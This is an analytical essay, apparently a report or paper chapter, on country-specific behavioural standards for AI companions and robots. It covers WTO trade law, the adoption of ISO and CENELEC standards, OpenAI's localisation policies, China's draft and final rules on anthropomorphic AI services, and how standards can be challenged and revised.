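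The TBT Agreement covers goods but not services. A humanoid robot is a good, while a chatbot on a website is a service. A country's obligations on services depend largely on the commitments it has made for the sector in question. A robot whose behaviour is controlled by software on the manufacturer's server may count as both. The same AI companion could therefore face different trade rules as a robot and as a phone app.

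### Seals, films and public morals

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main treaty on trade in goods, lets countries break its rules when necessary to protect public morals. WTO panels have defined public morals as a community's or nation's standards of right and wrong conduct, and accept that these standards vary between places and over time.

The European Union used this exception to defend a ban on seal products, introduced because many Europeans were outraged at the way hunters killed seals. The ban exempted products from hunts by Inuit and other indigenous communities, and from hunts to manage marine resources. Canada and Norway complained, but the Appellate Body agreed in 2014 that the ban was necessary to protect public morals, as the WTO's *EC – Seal Products* (2021) summarises.

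The EU still lost, because a moral rule must not discriminate between countries in an arbitrary or unjustifiable way. Nearly all of Greenland's seal products qualified for the indigenous exemption, while most of Canada's and Norway's did not, and the EU couldn't reconcile this with its concern for seals. The EU kept the ban but later dropped the exemption for managing marine resources and required indigenous hunters to limit the animals' suffering as far as possible.

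By this reasoning, a country could probably ban robots that declare their love to their owners without having to convince anyone else that such declarations are wrong. But it would probably lose a challenge to the ban if it exempted its own manufacturers.

The Appellate Body applied GATT because it did not accept that the seal ban was a technical regulation. The ban depended on who had hunted the seal and why, which the Appellate Body did not regard as product characteristics. What a robot says and does is much more likely to count as one. If it does, the TBT Agreement would apply. That agreement has no separate exception for morals, so the country would have to argue that protecting morals is a legitimate objective. The panel that first heard the seal case accepted this argument, but its findings under the TBT Agreement lost their legal effect on appeal.

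China has used the same defence for cultural products. It allowed only state-owned companies to import books and films, arguing that these products could seriously harm public morals and that their content needed review at the border, according to *WTO Rules Against Chinese Trade Restrictions on Books, DVDs, Music, and Films* by the CECC, an American government commission. China lost, but the ruling concerned who could import films, and China could still keep out any film it found objectionable. The legal scholar Qin nevertheless thought China would have to restructure its censorship system to comply, and that it seemed unprepared to do so.

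The United States also lost when it defended tariffs on Chinese goods on moral grounds. *WTO Panel Rules Against U.S. Claim* reports that the 2020 panel gave countries a good deal of freedom to define their own morals but found that the United States had not proved the tariffs necessary.

Serpin, in *The Public Morals Exception After the WTO Seal Products Dispute*, describes concerns that such a broad exception could be used to disguise protectionism. *Sealing the Deal*, from the American Society of International Law, replies that a government cannot rely on an invented moral pretext and that the ban on unjustified discrimination prevents abuse. These three cases mostly support that reply, since each government lost over how its measure worked. But the safeguards protect foreign sellers, so a rule that made every robot, foreign or domestic, refuse to discuss homosexuality might easily pass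 them.

### National versions of a standard

A country can also adopt an international standard and change it. The ISO/IEC guide *Regional or national adoption of International Standards and other International Deliverables* (2005), which ISO (2005) confirmed as current in 2023, distinguishes identical from modified adoption. With identical adoption, any product that meets the national standard also meets the international one, and vice versa. China did this with the ISO safety standard for personal care robots, which it published as *GB/T 36530-2018* (2018).

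In a modified adoption, the national body may change the requirements if it identifies and explains each change. The guide lists four kinds of change. The examples here are invented, and assume an international clause that requires a care robot to alert a named contact if its user falls and doesn't respond:

| Kind of change | National version |
|---|---|
| Contains less | The clause does not apply in hospitals |
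| Contains more | The robot must also call an ambulance |
| Alters a part | The robot must call an ambulance instead of the contact |
| Adds an alternative | The robot may alert either the contact or a call centre |

ISO/IEC let countries deviate from international standards for reasons such as national security, health, climate and technology, but want them to keep deviations to a minimum. They expect a clearly marked deviation to disappear over time, because people will keep asking whether it is still necessary. That is a good outcome for an odd plug size, but a deviation that expresses a country's view of privacy may deserve to last. Even then, it is useful for people to have to defend it from time to time.

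European countries have less freedom to modify standards, because members of CENELEC, the European electrotechnical body, must adopt every European standard and withdraw conflicting national ones. But CENELEC's *A-deviations* explains that a member has a right to a deviation if the standard conflicts with its national law. The committee can check that the conflict is real, but may not challenge the law. It lists the deviation in an annex and, when the standard is reviewed every five years, asks whether the deviation is still valid. The procedure also covers products that one country bans, since that country's manufacturers may still want to make them for export.

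CENELEC's deviations for national law would suit behavioural standards better than ISO's rule on negative votes, because a country would not have to present a moral objection as a technical one, though it would need a law to base the deviation on. CENELEC also allows deviations for national conditions that cannot change even over a long period, but its *Special National Conditions (SNC)* gives climate and electrical earthing as examples. A national tradition of keeping medical matters from one's children would be hard to fit into that category.

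Standards can differ by country without every test having to be repeated. In the IECEE scheme for electrical equipment, a manufacturer can use one test certificate to get approval in many countries, which must declare their national differences. IECEE's *IEC 60799:2018/AMD1:2022* lists these differences for one standard but does not guarantee their accuracy. Somebody would need to check a similar list for robots, since a mistake about when to call a user's family could be hard to put right.

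### How a supplier would do it

A company can vary an AI system's behaviour by country in several ways, which it would often combine:

| Method | How it works | Main cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local instructions | The supplier gives the model standing instructions for each country | Testing, since the text itself is cheap | Users talk the model out of them, or they work in one language only |
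| Filters | A separate program blocks or replaces some answers | Running it on every message and correcting its mistakes | It blocks harmless answers and misses reworded ones |
| Retrained versions | The supplier trains the model further on local examples | Data, computing and new tests after each update | Training changes other behaviour by accident, or the change does not last |
| Location checks | The system picks a version from its position, network or account | Little money, but some of the user's privacy | Travellers get the wrong version, and others disguise where they are |

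Local instructions are the natural place to start, since a few sentences can change a model's answers a good deal, as they did in Ko's tests. A robot's filters can be poor protection if they run on the supplier's server, because they stop working when the connection drops.

Testing would probably cost more than the changes. Suppose a supplier sells a different version in each of 40 countries, tests each version in five languages and updates its model every month. It would need 2,400 rounds of tests a year, compared with 60 for a single version. Software can run most of these cheaply, but people still have to judge whether, for example, an answer in Swahili to a grieving widow is kind.

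### What companies say and do

OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) is unusually specific about what localisation may change in ChatGPT. It may affect language and tone but not the substance or balance of facts. If the law requires OpenAI to leave something out, the answer must state what type of information is missing and why. The company must also mark anything it adds, and it has promised never to use its standing instructions to make ChatGPT deliberately less objective.

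OpenAI will not let any version of its models, including those it makes with governments, enable persecution or mass surveillance or be used to erode participation in civic life. Its first localised version was a modest pilot for students in Estonia, with local curricula and teaching methods. Some partnerships have other aims. The one with Chile, which OpenAI announced in November 2026, supports local start-ups, training for civil servants and the use of AI in public administration.

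OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) bars localisation from overriding its more binding principles "except as it relates to legal compliance". A government that wants ChatGPT to avoid a subject therefore has a better chance if it passes a law than if it only makes a request. It is unclear what OpenAI would do about a law that came close to breaching the spec's fixed limits, such as a ban on helping citizens organise petitions.

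The United Arab Emirates may be the first serious test. Semafor's *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* reported in February 2026 that OpenAI and G42 were working on a version of ChatGPT in the local Arabic dialect, possibly with content restrictions. One person who worked on the project said the country hoped its political line would be consistent with the monarchy's. Sherwood News' *OpenAI may tailor a version of ChatGPT for UAE* says the restrictions might include, for example, a ban on discussing LGBTQ+ topics. The global version would remain available, with changes where Emirati law required them. The Decoder's *OpenAI's UAE deal with G42 shows AI models are cultural products* says OpenAI chose to fine-tune an existing model to save money.

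A model that favoured the monarchy's politics would break OpenAI's promise about the balance of facts, if that promise applied. OpenAI makes it for products it offers directly to consumers, and a version that G42 ran itself might not count as one. The fixed limits would still apply, but they are much less specific about political slant.

Chinese companies vary their models too, as Alibaba did by making QwQ-32B stricter on its own website than in the downloadable copy.

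### A robot with four countries' rules

Suppose a French family living in Nairobi buys a Chinese-made robot there to keep the grandmother company. The robot comes with a software agent, which also manages a flat the family rents out in Recife, Brazil. The Kenyan, Brazilian and French rules in the table are invented. The Chinese rules are loosely based on the measures on anthropomorphic services, the planned ethics standard for humanoid robots and the guidance on agents. None of these would bind the robot in Kenya, but its factory settings might still follow them.

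| Situation | Maker's rules (China) | Rules of the place | User's rules (France) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grandmother says she wants to die and asks the robot to tell nobody | Call her emergency contact | Kenya: call a health worker | Tell nobody without her consent |
| The robot's camera records a visiting neighbour | Encrypt the images of her face | Kenya: ask her first | Delete the recording within a day |
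| The tenant in Recife asks who is writing | Give the agent's identity code | Brazil: say that it is an AI and name the landlord | Say that it is an AI, but keep the landlord's name private |

The maker's rules are the simplest to apply, because the robot behaves the same everywhere. But the robot might reveal the grandmother's secret to her son during a phone call because of a rule that neither of them has heard of and no Kenyan or French legislator approved.

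Local rules protect the neighbour and the tenant, who never chose the robot or the agent and can reasonably expect their own country's law to apply. These rules suit the grandmother less well, since she may not want to confide in a Kenyan health worker.

The rules of the user's home country come closest to what she expects. But a robot that applied rules by nationality would have to check everyone's nationality, and it might have to keep different degrees of secrecy for two people in the same room. Nationality is also an unusual basis for such rules. European data protection law, for example, depends mainly on where people and companies are, so it generally does not cover French citizens in Nairobi.

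The robot can satisfy all three sets of rules about the neighbour by asking her first, encrypting the images and deleting them within a day. Combining the rules works when each one only adds a duty. Combining them fails for the grandmother, because the robot cannot both call someone and tell nobody. A standard therefore has to specify which rule takes precedence when two conflict.

The best general rule is probably to apply the law of the place where the affected person is, just as French drivers in Kenya drive on the left. Users would be free to choose within that law, and the maker's settings would fill any gaps. Kenyan law would then decide the questions about the grandmother and the neighbour. The tenant's question is harder because the answer affects people in two countries. If Kenya protected the landlord's name and Brazil required the agent to reveal it, the family would have to break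 one law or stop letting the flat through the agent. The agent also may not know where the tenant is, since she could be writing from a third country, such as Portugal.

### Censorship or foreign values

The main objection to rules that differ by country is that governments will use them for censorship and discrimination. Once a company can change a model's answers for Estonian schools, it can use much the same tools to remove gay people from its answers in Abu Dhabi. A company with a single global version can at least tell a government that no other version exists. Local variation also does the most harm to people who have the least influence over local law.

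Defenders of national standards reply that a uniform rule also reflects the values of whoever writes it. If OpenAI or a Chinese ministry wrote one set of norms for the whole world, Kenyans would live under the values of people they never elected. This is already happening to some extent, because most models' moral answers have an American slant. OpenAI says governments consistently ask for systems they can adapt, not just translated ones. Refusing these requests would not necessarily prevent censorship, because a government can block the global version and offer its citizens a stricter domestic one.

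The case for letting standards differ by country is stronger for matters such as how a robot addresses older people, whether it calls a relative in an emergency, or at what age someone counts as an adult. Societies can reasonably differ on these, and people who dislike the local rule can find out about it and argue against it. The case is stronger still where an elected parliament has debated the rule.

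The objection is stronger where a rule restricts what people can learn about their government, or denies a minority protection that others get. A ban on discussing homosexuality does both if it also stops people from discussing the ban. Calling the ban a national value is a weak defence, because the people it silences belong to the nation too. In these cases, a minimum standard that no country can lower seems better than local choice, although the governments most likely to violate it are also the least likely to accept it.

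Telling users about omissions is a useful second best. A teenager in Abu Dhabi who learns that an answer leaves something out because of the law at least knows to look elsewhere. OpenAI's promise to say so in each answer would be worth writing into a standard and would take little effort, though some governments would object to the notice as much as to the omitted text.

### Countries with few drafters

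A small country can set its own rules without writing a whole standard. Modified adoption allows it to take an international text and change the two or three clauses it cares about. It can also accept other countries' rules as equivalent where they achieve the same aims, which the WTO agreement encourages. Under Article 12.4, developing countries should not be expected to use international standards that don't suit their development, financial and trade needs. That list does not include culture, so a country with a moral objection would do better to rely on a legitimate objective.

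Public purchasing may be the easiest route. The TBT Agreement does not cover the specifications that government bodies write for their own purchases. Those specifications fall under a separate agreement that only some countries have joined. A health ministry could therefore require every robot it buys to ask patients before recording them, without first showing that an ISO standard is inappropriate.

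Developing countries can also ask richer WTO members for technical help. The members best able to help are often those whose values the standards may encode, so it would be sensible to ask more than one.

The harder problem is getting companies to comply. Suppose a local version costs a manufacturer $200,000 a year to test and maintain. That adds $40 to the price of each robot in a country that buys 5,000 a year, and the manufacturer may prefer not to sell there. If ten such countries agreed on the same changes, the cost would fall to $4 a robot. The countries would have to settle their disagreements first, but neighbours with similar laws could probably agree on a short list of clauses.

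## Standards that can be challenged and revised

A country or company that dislikes a clause can also try to get it changed. This is sometimes easier than the persistence premise implies. The premise is that revision is hard because users would lose more than they gain from a new text, but experts replaced much of the Chinese-led architecture for connected devices at its first revision. Those experts already had seats on the committee, however, and most people affected by a behavioural standard do not.

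Suppose a companion app wrongly flags a woman as suicidal and phones her brother, because a standard requires the call. She needs five things to get that clause changed. She must be able to read it. The standards body must accept objections from people like her, which lawyers call having standing. Somebody must answer her objection with reasons, or the body could ignore every objection it receives. Somebody other than the drafters must be able to overrule them. And the standard must come up for revision on a known date, since otherwise the clause may stay until a scandal prompts a review.

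### How the existing procedures compare

No existing procedure gives her all five:

| | ISO and IEC | ITU | Chinese ministry rules and national standards | Company documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can she read the text? | Usually for a fee | Mostly free | Mostly free | Free |
| Can she object? | Through her national body | Through her government, on policy matters | Yes, while a draft is open for comment | Informally |
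| Must somebody answer? | The committee must deal with national bodies' comments | States must settle serious objections before approval | Apparently not in public | No |
| Can anyone overrule the drafters? | Yes, on appeal by a national body | One state can normally block approval | Yes, higher authorities | Only the company's own leaders |
| Is there a date for revision? | A review about every five years | No fixed date | About every five years for standards, none for the companion measures | No |

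ISO and IEC have the most complete procedure, but it serves national bodies. Their 2026 rules allow appeals against decisions of a subcommittee, its parent committee and the technical management board above both. An older edition of the rules also has the board consider "matters of principle" that national bodies raise. That might suit a moral objection better than a ballot, where a negative vote counts only if it comes with technical reasons. The woman cannot appeal herself, so she would have to persuade her national body to take up her case.

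ISO committees must review each standard every five years, according to *Confirm or Revise?* (2019), a column on the quality standard ISO 9001. If a flaw appeared soon after publication and nobody asked for an early revision, users might wait five years for the review and about three more for a new text, even if the standard covered an app that changes every month.

According to CEN's *Review of European Standards*, CEN, the general European standards body, does not do its own review of European standards that are identical to ISO ones. If ISO confirms the standard, the European version stands too. CEN and CENELEC have members in 34 countries, so one decision at ISO can keep a disputed clause in place in all of them.

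At the ITU, a single government can do what the woman cannot, as several did with the face recognition proposal. But a revised text needs the same kind of approval as a new one, so a government that likes a bad clause can use the same veto to block its removal that others could have used to keep it out.

In China, anyone can comment on a draft ministry rule, a broader right than ISO or the ITU offers. The State Council, China's cabinet, can also annul a ministry's rule. But the Cyberspace Administration of China's measures on anthropomorphic AI services require more of companies than the regulator seems to require of itself. Article 21 requires providers to set deadlines for handling complaints and tell people the result. An adult whom an app mistakes for a minor can appeal through the app, but minors who think the ban on virtual partners is wrong have no similar way to challenge it.

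OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution are easy to read and easy to change, so they are weak evidence for the premise that early standards persist. But that hardly makes them easier to challenge, because a company can improve its rule on distress alerts overnight and drop the improvement just as quickly.

### One draft and its final text

The measures on anthropomorphic services show how much a first text can change. The Cyberspace Administration of China published the draft on 27 December 2025 and accepted comments by email or post until 25 January. The final text followed on 10 April. The newsletter Geopolitechs translated both versions, the draft in *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* and the final text in *China Rolls Out Interim Regulations on AI Human-Like Interaction Services* (2026). These are the main differences:

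| Subject | Draft | Final text | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal users | A human takes over the conversation | No such duty | Dropped |
| Older users | No imitation of their relatives | No such ban | Dropped |
| Minors' chat histories | Guardians can ask for deletion | No such right | Dropped |
| Major safety risks | Act, keep records and tell the authorities | Act and keep records | Reporting duty dropped |
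| Culture in training data | Must reflect "excellent traditional Chinese culture" | No such requirement | Dropped |
| Training on users' chats | Separate consent for any chat | Separate consent only for sensitive personal information | Softened |
| Audits of minors' data | Every year | As other state rules require | Softened |
| Two hours of continuous use | Remind the user to stop for a while | Remind the user to watch the time | Softened |
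| Services covered | Any emotional interaction | Continuous emotional interaction, with exemptions such as customer service | Narrowed |
| Companionship for minors | Allowed with a guardian's consent | No virtual partners or relatives; consent for other services only under 14 | Stricter in part, looser in part |
| Emergency contacts at registration | Minors and older users | All users | Widened |
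| Alerting contacts about financial danger | Older users | All users | Widened |
| Flattery that causes dependence | Not mentioned | Banned | Added |
| Subversion and "historical nihilism" | Not named | Banned | Added |
| Fines | None of its own | Up to 200,000 yuan | Added |
| Use in childcare | Not mentioned | Encouraged | Added |

Geopolitechs describes some of this as a more pragmatic approach that relaxes rigid requirements. That is fair for the audits and the human takeover. But its list of key changes omits the one that probably matters most for privacy, which extends emergency contacts and financial alerts to all users. If a 35-year-old tells a chatbot about a disastrous investment, his mother could learn of it by that evening.

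The consent rule for training also softened less than it appears. Chinese law treats information about health and religion as sensitive, and people tell companion apps a good deal about both, so companies will still need consent to train on some of the most revealing chats.

The final text restricts teenagers more than the draft did by banning virtual partners and relatives, but otherwise it gives a 16-year-old more freedom. She does not need her parents' permission, and they have lost the right to have her chats deleted.

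### Did the comments matter?

The final text changed on four points that critics had questioned. In December, Geopolitechs warned that the consent rule would make training data "almost impossible to obtain", and that parents who thought their teenager was addicted could have years of the teenager's conversations deleted. In January, Jia and Long (2026), of the law firm Han Kun, suggested that the meaning of "emotional interaction" might need clarifying. The legal scholar Jeremy Daum had criticised the human takeover.

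The changes to the draft may not have been a response to criticism. The Cyberspace Administration issued the draft alone and the final text with four other agencies, any of which could have asked for changes. The regulator may also have published a strict draft expecting to relax it. And critics objected to so many clauses that some of their complaints were bound to match the changes.

The consent rule shows the difficulty. In February Singer and Sheehan called it a "prime candidate" for softening or removal, and officials later softened it. They had noted that almost all the companies train on users' conversations, and that regulators had been trying not to damage China's competitiveness in AI. Officials might therefore have softened the rule even if nobody had written in.

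Comments cannot easily explain the stricter changes either. Someone may have asked the regulator to collect emergency contacts from every user, but none of the published criticism mentioned here did. The accounting firm PwC (2023) reports that China's 2023 rules on generative AI lost their fines between draft and final text, and says the final version fully absorbed the feedback. In 2026, the final text added fines. Drafts in China can clearly change, but not always in the direction companies would like.

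The political clauses give some idea of what was open to change. The requirement on traditional culture disappeared, while the one on core socialist values in training data stayed. Geopolitechs had doubted that companies could put either into practice. The list of banned political content grew longer. This is consistent with a regulator that gives way on cost and practicality but not on the Party's authority, although one pair of texts is weak evidence.

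The regulator does not appear to have published the comments or its replies. If it had, researchers could check whether any new wording came from a submission, and whether users' letters had as much effect as those from companies. ISO committees normally record their decision on each comment, so changes can be traced this way, but mostly by people inside the committee.

The industry ministry took comments on its draft humanoid robot guideline from 25 August to 23 September 2026, Xinhua reported. The comment period was as long as the one for the companion measures, but much shorter than an ISO enquiry vote. The guideline mainly plans which standards to write, so a nurse could have argued that it lacked one on lifting patients, but could not have objected to the wording of standards that had not been drafted. One of its stated principles is to allow "dynamic updates", which is promising, but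 a set review date would be more useful to someone who wants to challenge a standard.

### Getting hold of the text

ISO, IEC and many national bodies sell their standards, so when a law relies on one, people have to pay to read part of the rules they live under. In March 2024 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that harmonised standards must be available free of charge, since they become part of EU law. *Is it really all about the money?*, a commentary on the case, notes that the European standards bodies rely on sales for funding. According to Euronews' *Court ruling casts doubt on bloc's standards bodies funding* (2024), the applicants' lawyers expected "a full reset" of the European system, while CEN and CENELEC insisted that their copyright was intact.

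The reset has not happened so far. IBF Solutions' *New ruling in the case of 'Free access to harmonised standards'* (2026) describes how national bodies set up platforms where people can consult the standards. ISO and IEC went to court in December 2024 over the disclosure of their own texts. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Case T-631/24* (2025) records their complaint that the European Commission had neither consulted them nor properly assessed whether the public interest justified disclosing international standards, as opposed to harmonised ones.

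A second ruling, in April 2026, shows why access is not enough. A Dutch foundation that campaigns against youth smoking argued that filter cigarettes exceeded the EU's limits for tar, nicotine and carbon monoxide. EU law requires laboratories to measure these with ISO methods. A Dutch court had found that these methods did not adequately reflect how people smoke, because smokers block part of the filter when they hold a cigarette. A machine that leaves the filter clear can therefore measure less tar than a smoker inhales.

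The Court of Justice of the European Union agreed in *Harmful substances emitted by filter cigarettes* (2026) that the foundation must have free access to the ISO standards, and said the EU must pay for it. But the court held that the foundation could not insist on a different method, because it had been able to read the standards. To change the test, which it considered wrong, the foundation would have to persuade ISO or the EU's legislators.

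The same could easily happen with AI companions. If EU law cited a standard test for how chatbots respond to distress, a suicide prevention charity could read the test for free and find that it rewarded cold, legalistic answers. That finding would not change the result for a company that had passed.

CEN and CENELEC (2026) welcomed the judgment and stressed that the court had again said nothing against copyright. Their position is understandable, since somebody has to pay for committees and editors. If public money replaced the lost sales, as the court requires for the standards in this case, free access need not ruin them. But the rulings cover only standards that EU law relies on. A care-robot standard that no law cites can stay behind a paywall, and so can its drafts. If a law later cites the standard, a patients' group may first see the text only then, when it is harder to change than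 it was in draft.

### Who can afford to object

Taking part in a standard's working group costs far more than buying a copy of the standard. Suppose the group meets four times a year for three years and each trip costs $3,000. A charity would spend $36,000 on travel for one standard, before paying anyone to read the drafts. A robot maker can treat this as a business expense. Online meetings reduce the travel costs, but the charity still needs someone who knows the subject well enough to notice, for example, that a definition of "harm" leaves out humiliation.

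Even large organisations often have to influence standards indirectly. When ISO reviewed ISO 26000, its guidance on social responsibility, each national standards body had to say whether to confirm, revise or withdraw it. The employers' organisation IOE and the union confederation ITUC issued a joint statement for their members to use in lobbying those bodies. They could do this because they have members in many countries. People who have had a bad experience with a companion app have no such network, and may not want to tell an official about it.

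Rights and consumer groups are scarce on standards committees, in China and elsewhere. International organisations can join ISO committees as liaisons, but they cannot vote. Paying for a few rights and consumer groups to attend would probably do more to open standards to challenge than adding another level of appeal, because changing a first draft is much easier than overturning a published text. The groups would still need scrutiny, since a consumer organisation in Brussels may know little about what older people in Nairobi want.

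### Can a standard be too open to challenge?

People use standards partly to settle arguments. A manufacturer will not redesign a robot for a rule that may change next spring, and a laboratory cannot compare this year's results with last year's if the test keeps changing. Even uncertainty about a revision causes trouble. The ISO 9001 committee set up a group to consider the standard's future while it was still reviewing the standard, and *Confirm or Revise?* reports that certified companies, auditors and consultants were unsure what would happen. Companies could also use repeated appeals to delay rules that reduce their sales, and they can afford more appeals than a charity can.

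This is a good argument against constant revision, but how often to revise depends on what a revision costs. Suppose each one costs companies *K* in total, and the yearly harm from outdated clauses grows by *g* for every year since the last revision. With a revision every *T* years, the average yearly cost is

*K* / *T* + *gT* / 2, which is lowest when *T* = √(2*K* / *g*).

If *K* is $8 million and *g* is $1 million, the best interval between revisions is four years, and the average cost is $4 million a year. Revising every year would cost $8.5 million a year. But if a revision only requires new instructions for a chatbot, *K* might be $500,000, and the best interval falls to one year. These numbers are invented, and people with different values would disagree about *g*. Still, it seems sensible to separate the rules on what a robot says from the rules on its joints, and to revise the speech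 rules more often.

Numbered versions limit the disruption because a company can keep to the old version for a fixed period while it prepares for the new one. But a law can go on citing an outdated version, as Britain's law on connected devices does. The 2026 ISO/IEC rules also provide for stability dates. In IEC's practice, a text stays unchanged until its stability date, so manufacturers can judge when it is safe to invest and critics can plan when to press for changes.

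An expiry date goes further, because it requires a clause's supporters, rather than its opponents, to win the vote. Suppose that changing a clause takes two-thirds of the votes, and that 60 per cent of countries have come to dislike a duty to phone users' families. Those countries are too few to remove the duty, but they could block its renewal if it expired after three years unless two-thirds voted to keep it. The drawback is that just over a third of countries could also end a clause that most want.

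A ban on encouraging suicide should not lapse because a committee missed a deadline. Expiry dates therefore suit clauses on which societies disagree, such as the duty to phone families. If the committee needed time to replace such a clause, the old one could stay in force for a few months.
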